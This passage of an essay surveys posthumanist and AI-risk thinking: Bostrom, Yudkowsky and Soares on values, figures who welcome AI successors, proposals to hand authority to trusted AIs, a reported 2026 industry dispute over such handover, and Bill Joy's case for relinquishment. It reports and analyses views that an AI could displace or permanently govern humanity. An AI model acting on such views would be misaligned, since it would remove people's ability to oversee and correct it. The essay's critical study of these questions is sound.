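In a chapter of *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008), which also includes Bostrom's essay, the political scientist Charles Rubin argues that transhumanists' belief in diversity is consistent with human extinction, and that their willingness to support so many ways of not being human is nihilistic. He is right about the consistency, because if everyone freely chose to become something else, no humans in today's sense would be left, even if nobody had died. Whether that is nihilism depends on what people lose in the process, which Bostrom's conditions address. Bostrom also suggests that we might count posthumans as a kind of human.

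### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that superintelligence has gone well and solved every practical problem. Machines do all the paid work, which he calls "shallow redundancy" because people could still fill their days with exercise, hobbies and raising children. "Deep redundancy" would remove the point of many of those activities. If a pill gave you all the benefits of exercise, you would not need to run, and a robot might be better than you at raising your children.

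Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do by agreeing not to carry the ball to the hole. Some natural purposes might also remain, because some things have value only if a particular person does them. For example, a grandmother who wants her grandson to visit will not be satisfied with a robot, however charming.

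Bostrom takes the problem of purpose much more seriously in the book than in his 2008 essay, which says in a few lines that posthumans can take on harder challenges if the old ones become too easy. That reply does not work in a solved world, where a machine can meet the harder challenges as well. A surgeon whose patients would die without her has a kind of purpose that may disappear. Bostrom still thinks such a future could be wonderful, but he accepts that we would lose something.

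### Why a posthumanist would fear AI

Yudkowsky looks forward to strange new minds but does not welcome a superintelligence as one of them, and he explains why in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us and pursue pleasures he could never understand. He regards that as what happens "if things go right". If they go wrong, he expects a dull and worthless future.

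He argues that human values have many parts, and that losing just one could ruin everything. For example, a mind that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition could find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of helping a friend but not care whether the friend existed. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them.

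He also doesn't expect a superintelligence to acquire the missing values just by being intelligent. Boredom, for instance, evolved partly to solve the problem of how long an animal should explore before settling for the best thing it has found. An AI built to maximise something could solve the same problem by exploring for a while and then doing one thing for ever. If its goal were to make paperclips, a universe made of them would satisfy that goal completely.

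Soares makes a similar point in the dialogue *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. One speaker imagines how humanity would look to an AI that wanted only tiny squiggles. We would seem monomaniacal, because we would keep turning galaxies into happy civilisations and never spare one for squiggles. Those civilisations would seem much the same to the AI, however varied we found them. So we should not count on a superintelligence to create a varied universe unless someone gives it our taste for variety.

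If a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, as Yudkowsky argues, people may also have reason to fear one another's values and those of their posthuman descendants. He would have to answer that people share the values that matter and that gradual change can preserve them, but this rests partly on hope about what posthumans will value. He also assumes that the AI will pursue its goals to the limit. An AI that was content with one galaxy could have bad values without ruining the rest.

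If Yudkowsky is right, though, a posthumanist has more to lose from misaligned AI than most people. Like others, she fears for everyone now alive, but she also fears losing the centuries of life she hopes for and the new kinds of people who might come after us.

The same hope can tempt people to take risks. Suppose a woman of 40 expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence. With superintelligence, she will live another 1,000 years if it goes well and die at once if it goes badly. If she cares only about her own expected years of life, she should accept a risk of death of up to 96%.

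Waiting could still be much better for her. If the risk is 50% today and ten years of safety research would cut it to 10%, building superintelligence now would give her about 500 expected years, while waiting would give her more than 850, even after allowing for a 3% chance that she dies in the meantime. But an 80-year-old with a 50% chance of surviving the decade would get only about 450 years by waiting, so she should want to go ahead now. This kind of posthumanist may support a long pause when she is young and oppose it when she is old. At any age, she has a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban unless something else might cure ageing.

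In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that, for people now alive, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth taking. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

### What they say now

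Yudkowsky's hopes seem to have changed little since 2007. Torres quotes the phrase "glorious transhumanist future" from Yudkowsky's interview with the science writer Adam Becker for *More Everything Forever* (2025). But his view of how to reach that future has changed. In 2009 he thought we could probably build powerful AIs that would be neither conscious nor meddlesome. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in an interview with The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity, he discussed human augmentation as a safer path.

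Soares stated his position in 2022, with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger. He wants humanity to build, befriend and become new sorts of minds, and he expects the best future to look unrecognisably alien. He also thinks giving up superintelligence for ever would be a catastrophic mistake. This comes close to the loss claim, but it is about a technology rather than about becoming posthuman.

His reasons are unusual. He guessed that if humanity never built superintelligence, there was an 80% chance that aliens or their AIs would eventually overpower us. If no aliens came, his very rough odds imply about an 82% chance that humans without advanced AI or radically enhanced minds would still reach some kind of utopia, at least as good as a universe full of flourishing "merely human" civilisations, many of them running on computers. He would still consider this a huge tragedy compared with what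 superintelligence could achieve. But someone who shared his other views and did not expect hostile aliens would have much less reason to dread a permanent ban.

In a September 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, Soares called for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Torres thinks the title of Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is misleading, because they really mean that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future. Torres is a hostile critic, but what Soares wrote in 2022 supports this reading. His strategy has changed more than his hopes: in 2022 he saw no plausible way to keep humanity from ever building superintelligence, and by 2025 he was asking governments to stop the research. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also takes the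 danger seriously, objects to a permanent ban.

Toby Ord is more cautious. In *The Precipice* he warns that changing ourselves would carry risks of its own, but he also writes that preserving humanity for ever as it is now may squander the greater part of our potential. He thus treats a posthuman future as an aspiration and suggests that forgoing it could be a loss.

Other statements set a demanding standard for the future without saying that humans ought to become posthuman, though they are easy to mistake for a posthuman goal. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a future could look like a utopia to common sense and still lose most of its possible value through a single moral error, such as mistreating digital minds. A person could accept this argument while hoping that humans stay as they are.

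At least one early member of this circle, Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk for many years, no longer calls himself a transhumanist. In "Why I no longer identify as transhumanist", an essay on LessWrong's *Transhumanism* page, he writes that transhumanism had once given him hope, but he lost interest because little seemed to be happening and he could not do much to help.

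## Would AI-risk thinkers accept AI in humanity's place?

Most of the people who want a posthuman future want humans to be the ones who become posthuman. Accepting an AI in humanity's place is a different position, and arguments about it often confuse three outcomes:

- Voluntary change: people choose to enhance themselves or upload their minds, perhaps until nobody like us is left.
- Displacement: AI kills people or pushes them aside against their will. Campaigners against a "race to replace" humanity fear this.
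- Handover: people let AI make the important decisions and go on living as humans.

### Torres's word "pro-extinctionist"

Torres uses "pro-extinctionist" for both people who favour voluntary change and those who would accept displacement. This usage rests on a distinction in Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023). In a "terminal" extinction our species disappears for good, while in a "final" extinction it disappears and leaves no successors. A transhumanist may dread final extinction but be untroubled by terminal extinction. Torres thinks the public should know this, because most people who hear a call to prevent human extinction assume the speaker wants our species to survive.

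That is a fair point, but "extinction" covers very different outcomes. On an island of 10,000 people, each generation might accept a few more enhancements until, after several centuries, a biologist would call the islanders a new species. Alternatively, an AI might kill all 10,000 in a night and fill the island with machines. Both are terminal extinctions with successors, but only the second involves killing the islanders. Similarly, a village could be called "depopulated" whether its people emigrated or soldiers shot them, but it would be misleading to call someone who supports the right to emigrate "pro-depopulation".

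Torres could reply that consent is rarely unanimous, and that the islanders who refused enhancement might not survive long among neighbours who had accepted it. That danger is real, but it makes extinction a possible result of the posthumanist's plan, while the word implies that extinction is the aim.

In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) applies the label to Scott Alexander, who had challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to debate the dangers of AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", which is close to the loss claim. But according to Torres, Alexander hopes an aligned superintelligence would transform "those who want to be transformed". Everyone else would remain human, so our species would survive unless something else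 ended it.

### People who welcome AI successors

Some people would accept AI in humanity's place. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that "we should not resist succession". He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

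In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that power will pass to AI or to augmented humans, and he encouraged people to take pride in what they had made. His argument had four steps. He said that no single authority decides what everyone will do, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will tend to gain resources and power over time.

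The four steps support a forecast, but someone could accept all four and still be horrified by the outcome. The forecast is weakest at the first step, since governments can sometimes agree to restrain a technology without a world government.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Our distant biological descendants would probably have values that we found strange or repellent, just as our values would shock our distant ancestors. Hanson makes the moral argument that if we accept this in our descendants, we should also accept it in AIs, which will have learned from us and inherited much of our culture. The comparison weakens the objection that AIs would be too different from us, but it doesn't justify AIs displacing living people, because descendants normally take over only after their ancestors die.

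Ginevra Lily Davis goes further than either of them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes her view that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that making our successors might therefore fulfil humanity's purpose. Teslo has also heard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but does not think this view is common.

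Neither Sutton nor Hanson is an AI-risk thinker as the term is used here. Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity but does not present this as a warning, and Hanson has argued against Yudkowsky's fears since 2008.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, more clearly accepts replacement. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, and not humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He mainly wants the successor to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and forms of life instead of settling into a fixed routine. Faggella fears that companies racing one another will build something with neither quality, so he wants international coordination to slow them down. He can therefore campaign with people who want no successor at all, though they would disagree if someone built a machine he considered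 worthy.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Elon Musk has repeatedly compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it. Arena's *The Silicon Man* reprints two of his posts on this. In August 2014 he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it increasingly probable that we were. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be one. On 5 October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

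Torres collected some reactions to the post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and burned it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's AI company, said Musk was claiming that we are building a successor species.

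Musk seems to have moved from dread to something like approval. But the post is a single sentence, and it leaves open what happens to people once superintelligence has reached the stars. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Musk recently repeated his old prediction that humans will become "like pet Labradors", which implies that people would survive but lose control of their lives. Musk has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI.

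Musk counts as an AI-risk thinker. In the HBO interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he called AI an "existential threat" and said humans would have to merge with machines to overcome it. If Marcus has read him correctly, Musk is the most powerful person to have warned that AI could replace humanity and then accepted it.

### What would make a successor worth having?

Some AI-risk thinkers who work to prevent AI from displacing humanity have also considered whether any AI could deserve to inherit the universe. The safety researcher Paul Christiano addressed this question in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He thinks an unaligned AI, meaning one whose preferences differ from ours, could still flourish in a way we would be glad about, and he calls such an AI a "good successor".

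His test compares giving an AI control of the world with a gamble in which humanity has a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. The AI is a good successor if you would rather give it control than take the gamble. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so the successor's future has to be worth at least 90.

Christiano disagrees with the many people who assume that almost any advanced AI would be an acceptable successor to humanity. They think of AIs as our children, but he says we could just as well compare them to the companies we create. An AI that spread through the galaxy might make its own strange kind of art, or it might be an automated PepsiCo pursuing some strange form of profit. He also worries about misplaced sympathy, since a company can design an AI to seem lovable regardless of its goals.

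Christiano treated a good successor as a fallback and thought alignment far more likely to produce a good outcome. When he forced himself to guess, he said that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to align them, and that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. He was mainly asking what AIs would do with other stars and galaxies, and set aside what would happen to people on Earth. So he accepts a conditional version of the replacement claim about the cosmos, which doesn't commit him to approving of anyone's death.

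Soares sets a different condition in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He would be glad to see very alien minds flourish if they cared about varied and happy lives, but he does not expect an AI to care about this merely because it is intelligent. His argument is therefore mostly an answer to Sutton, since it accepts that a worthy successor is possible but not that we should expect to get one by accident.

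The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essays on "otherness" and control, replied to Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other" and want too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith takes the complaint seriously. He thinks AIs might matter morally and wants people to approach them with gentleness and curiosity.

But he also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and loved them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Treadwell was right that bears are worth caring about but wrong about what they might do. Similarly, an AI could deserve our kindness without being fit to run the world.

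Carlsmith does not require an AI to share all our values, any more than we require it of our neighbours. He cares more whether it respects others' boundaries and leaves room for ways of life unlike its own. An AI that killed everyone for their resources would fail this test, even if it were conscious and had excellent plans for the galaxy. Christiano and Soares judge a successor mainly by the future it would create, while Carlsmith adds a reason to care how it came to power.

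### Handing over to trusted AIs

In a handover, people agree to let AI take their place but do not change themselves, which distinguishes it from both displacement and voluntary change. The most detailed proposal is in *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors. They present its main path, Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction.

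In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies must publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries deter cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to one another's computing power. Plan A argues that if the present race continues, humans will lose control of AI, or a tiny group will control the only superintelligences. It proposes the delay so that humanity reaches superintelligence slowly and with many parties watching.

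In *AI 2040 Plan A*, people hand over to AIs once the AIs are trustworthy enough. One author explained in the discussion below the launch post that by the epilogue, the AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The epilogue details possible solutions to make them concrete, but in practice, the author wrote, "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point". The author conceded that making AIs this competent at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Plan A would address this by giving many people years to work with roughly human-level AIs before anyone builds a superintelligence.

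Humans remain in this future. One commenter says the epilogue gives everyone a claim on space worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and another notes that it has rules against slavery and torture. Torres summarises the plan as willingly giving "all the power" to virtuous superintelligences, and objects that its supporters have not thought hard enough about how the change from human to AI rule would happen. With these property rights, the handover would not mean extinction, but they do not resolve Torres's objection, because people who own galaxies can still be powerless if an AI enforces their ownership and nobody can overrule it.

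*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* puts the threshold for handing off to AIs at roughly the point where they could automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. By default, people would hand off to AIs at that level once they had made sure the AIs were aligned. According to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, humans can no longer control AIs by force or supervision once the AIs are capable enough, so one of the main options is to let trusted AIs manage the danger. These AIs would build their own successors, handle other threats and make the strategic decisions. For this to go well, they must not be scheming against us and must be good enough at these tasks.

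Teslo understands Alexander to favour a broader handover, in which people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned would tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and asks how most of humanity would ever have consented to the handover.

Whether handing power to an AI is acceptable depends largely on whether people could take it back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps control over the rest of her life because she can refuse the next operation. If nobody could ever dismiss the AI, humanity would have permanently disempowered itself, which is one of the outcomes AI-risk thinkers warn about. Supporters of such a handover have to argue that a permanent loss of control can be acceptable when people choose it and the AI is good.

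### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Axios turned this into a public argument between AI companies. Mills reported, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited a product slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

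The article quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. He also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

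Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports him saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that reporters had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks, although Castro notes that he referred to essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight.

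His distinction covers most of the remarks that Axios quoted. Letting an AI choose drug doses in a hospital does not give up self-government, because a parliament can still forbid it. The essay's economy is harder to classify, since much of governing is deciding who gets what. Handing over enough separate tasks might also amount to handing over government. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A parliament that no longer understood what was happening would keep its legal powers but would not know how to use them.

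Two of Amodei's rivals had defended human control before the article appeared. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference earlier in November. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

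Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This estimate may be unreliable, because Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing. Ball told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who expects it thinks it is good.

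In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the companies' leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. Every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, Altman, Wang and Amodei cannot keep their promise of human control while their companies pursue superintelligence.

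## Why did Bill Joy want to give up dangerous technologies?

Long before Mowshowitz suggested that people may keep control only by not building superintelligence, Bill Joy argued for something similar in an April 2000 cover story for the technology magazine Wired. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, had spent his career building new technology. He feared that the next wave of it could wipe out humanity. Unlike Yudkowsky and Bostrom, he also disliked the idea of becoming posthuman.

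### The conversation that alarmed him

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traces his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's judgement about the future. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which people become nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology.

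The passage in the book that troubled Joy most supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, people let the machines make their own decisions. They hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Nobody gives up power on purpose, and the machines don't seize it. In the second case, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might exterminate everyone else, or persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. A kinder elite might look after them, but they would live like domestic animals.

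Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. The first case resembles Harari's later fear that people will lose track of what is happening.

Joy found an economic version of the same danger in a book by Hans Moravec, the roboticist who called intelligent machines our "mind children". Moravec expected robots in a completely free market to displace people as northern mammals displaced southern marsupials after a land bridge joined North and South America. The northern mammals had only slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, yet they displaced almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Competing robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until humans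 could not afford to live. Governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time, but Moravec thought robots would succeed us in the end.

### Weapons that need only knowledge

Joy worried about three technologies: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which means building things from individual atoms and molecules. He thought they differed from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but if a tiny robot copied itself every hour, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 16 million after a day.

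A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and for decades only governments could build one. Joy expected that individuals and small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies without rare materials or large facilities. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His main fear about genetic engineering was that someone would make a plague, by accident or as an act of war or terrorism. On nanotechnology, he quoted Eric Drexler, the person who had done most to popularise the field, who warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days.

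Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so a race could start without a war or an enemy. Joy thought such a race was perhaps the greatest risk, because it would be very hard to stop.

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Leslie's estimate covered the next five centuries, which Joy does not mention, and both figures are informed guesses. But they imply a much higher risk than scientists accepted before the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, 100,000 times lower than Leslie's figure.

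The three technologies have less in common than Joy suggests. The programmer Hal Finney objected on the extropians' email list that they pose very different threats (Finney (2000), in *Re: Responses to Joy in Wired*). An engineered virus is so dangerous because it replicates itself, but neither Kaczynski's scenario nor Moravec's depends on self-replication. People could come to rely completely on machines even if companies built them one at a time in ordinary factories.

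### What would people have to give up?

Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". He saw problems with two alternatives. He thought spreading into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers would probably follow those who left. Building defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system Drexler had proposed for the planet, was also risky because the system might attack the living things it was supposed to protect.

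Taken literally, Joy's proposal would not end all work in the three fields. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, and he wrote of giving up "certain" technologies within each field. But he never listed them, so critics who thought he wanted a total ban were assuming more than he had said. He hoped that humanity would first agree on where it wanted to go and then work out what to relinquish.

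Under Joy's proposal, governments would make treaties, companies would open their laboratories and computer systems to inspectors, and scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

Joy's model for giving up dangerous technologies was the renunciation of biological weapons. The United States gave them up without waiting for other countries, because it realised that they would take enormous effort to invent but would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and a similar treaty on chemical weapons in 1993. Joy saw the history of the atomic bomb as a warning. In 1946 the United Nations considered a plan to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency but never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

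Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can detect radioactivity, and governments can confine weapons research to national laboratories. Gene editing uses much the same equipment whether a company wants to cure a disease or cause one. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with new legal protection for trade secrets so that companies could be open about their work. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

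Joy's best example, the American decision to give up biological weapons, is weaker than he makes it sound. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, and the convention has never had inspectors. The American decision shows that a country can safely give up a weapon before its rivals do, but not that it can tell whether they have followed.

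### His doubts about becoming posthuman

Joy had a separate objection to Kurzweil's future. He asked how likely we are to be "ourselves or even human" after we download ourselves into machines, which Bostrom calls uploading. He thought a robot's existence would probably not be like a human one in any sense we understand. He also disagreed with Moravec, writing that the robots would in no sense be our children.

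He gives no real argument for this. Searle's remark in the bar could have been one, since a downloaded person who was not conscious would be nobody, but Joy reports the remark without endorsing it. He had also put his worry to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kurzweil's book quotes Hillis as saying "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". Joy could not share this calm. Hillis had not answered his worry either, because people can get used to a change and still be different people at the end of it.

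Joy developed two of his other objections more fully. He feared that genetic engineering could divide humanity into separate and unequal species, which would undermine the idea of equality on which democracy rests. He also questioned whether people should hope to live almost for ever. Borrowing from the French writer Jacques Attali, he contrasted the dream of eternity with a dream of fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on that of others. But he counted longer average lives and cures for most diseases among the real benefits of the new technologies. He therefore rejected the aspiration, loss and replacement claims, while his view of the permission claim depended on how dangerous a given enhancement would be for everyone else.

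Max More, the founder of modern transhumanism, called Joy's comments about losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand" and left them for a separate reply. His other writing makes his answer fairly clear. His response to the journalist Erik Davis, *Full text of my response to Erik Davis from Feedmag* (More, 2000), describes transhumanism as the "supercharged heir" to humanism. More accepts that people could change themselves until the word "human" no longer fits, but he thinks they would leave behind only the limits that make human life worse. On this view, a man who chooses to get rid of his arthritis and double his memory loses nothing worth keeping.

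Joy's best reply to More's list of improved abilities is to ask who would have them, since they would not benefit someone who did not survive the procedure. But this reply works only against downloading and other drastic changes. The man without arthritis is plainly still the same person, so Joy could object to that change only on grounds of equality.

### Does either argument need the other?

The argument about safety does not depend on the argument about identity, because an engineered plague would kill transhumanists along with everyone else. *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a post on the extropians' list, distinguishes the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of all minds that resemble ours. According to the post, extropians could accept the first but would not support a world in which grey goo or a biotechnological mistake killed everyone. The post adds that many people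 would consider a wholly non-biological humanity no better than extinction.

Joy's doubt about identity does not depend on danger either. Even if downloading were perfectly reliable and nobody could use it as a weapon, he could still refuse it on the grounds that a machine with his memories would not be him. But this is only a reason for him to refuse. To justify stopping other people from downloading themselves, he would need to show that their choice harmed someone else, perhaps by creating the unequal species he feared.

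The two arguments affect each other when people weigh risks against benefits. Someone who would gamble her life for another thousand years has no reason to take any risk if a copy would live those years instead. Joy's doubt about identity therefore makes relinquishment seem a much smaller sacrifice to him than to people who expect to survive the change.

### Kurzweil and More: the cost of stopping

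Wired printed 85 responses to the essay. An extropian who had expected its readers to criticise Joy harshly was disappointed to find that most of the responses were favourable (*Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000)). The most substantial criticism came from people who agreed with Joy that the technologies were possible.

Kurzweil was one of them, and often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers far-fetched. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argues that nobody can stop nanotechnology as a field, because all other technologies are shrinking toward it and countless separate projects are working on it. He says that any country that gave up technological progress would commit economic suicide, and that cancer patients would lose treatments because someone might one day misuse the same knowledge. A broad ban, he argues, would also drive the work underground and leave terrorists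 with all the expertise.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which researchers would agree not to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another safeguard would be to build replicators that hold no instructions of their own and must get them from a secure central computer, which could stop the copying by cutting them off. Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, because he thought the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks.

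Joy has a fair answer to the claim that dangerous technologies are inevitable, since countries had already given up whole classes of weapons and, as he wrote of the new technologies, "we aren't trying yet". To the objection that the benefits would be lost, he could reply that he wanted to stop only what was too dangerous. The comparison with computer viruses did not persuade him, because a virus at worst disables a machine or a network. Kurzweil expected people to defend themselves much more vigorously against something lethal, but even a vigorous defence can come too late if the first failure kills everyone. Kurzweil told Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) that if he and Joy disagreed, it was over how finely to draw the line.

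More's disagreement was much deeper. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up such useful technologies, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would be disarming themselves. He also thought Joy had failed to count most deaths. Ageing kills people one by one, which More called the "serial extinction of humanity", and the technologies Joy feared might stop it. To deal with dangerous AI, More proposed absorbing it into ourselves step by step, so that humans and AI would never become opposing sides.

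More added that relinquishment would not necessarily be the right choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Joy could answer that extinction would also end everything else More valued. And if merging with machines destroys the people who do it, as Joy's doubt about identity suggests it might, More's remedy would bring about one of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent.

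Several people who wrote to Wired feared the enforcement of a ban more than the technology. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, predicted a worldwide police state that would be about as effective as the war on drugs. The novelist Vernor Vinge was wary of any ban that the authorities could enforce only by keeping the forbidden technology for themselves. Joy came to argue that the technology itself threatened liberty. Three years later, in the Wired interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he suggested that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties, since governments would restrict those liberties to protect the public from terrorists.

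### McGinnis: build safe AI first

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis, who wrote about AI alone, thought Joy's proposal was bound to fail because an AI ban would be even harder to enforce than a nuclear one. There are only a few ways to build a nuclear bomb, all of which need a lot of equipment, while researchers could follow many possible routes to AI "in a garage". He did not expect an oath to help, because many scientists would refuse to take it, governments would not let others keep it, and industry would offer scientists a lot of money to break it. Even a sincere scientist could not know which discovery would eventually lead to a dangerous machine.

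McGinnis wanted the American government to fund "friendly" AI, which would never decide by itself to harm people. As in medical research, expert panels would award grants to projects that advanced AI and included safeguards. If friendly AI got a head start, it could help protect people from the other kinds. McGinnis thought this was feasible because humans got their drive for power from evolution, and a machine need not have one. A machine might be indifferent to us, but he thought programmers could fix that fairly easily by making it take human values into account.

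A head start is useful only if the first powerful AI really is friendly. Joy already doubted that people could ensure this, because he had struggled for his whole career to make software reliable and had concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things. Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values supports the same doubt.

McGinnis's point about garages was reasonable in 2010 but is weaker now. The most capable AI systems come from companies with enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find much more easily than a garage. His objection would become stronger again if researchers learned to build equally powerful systems cheaply, and even now anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other file.

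McGinnis mentions in a footnote that the Singularity Institute also considered relinquishment infeasible. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its president, Soares, wants a ban.

### Were Joy's forecasts too simple?

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two writers on technology and society, accused Joy of looking only at what a technology might do and ignoring the people who would have to accept it. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) compares him to a physicist who predicted in 1940 that every household would soon run on its own supply of uranium. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years protesters, regulators and shoppers had forced the industry to retreat.

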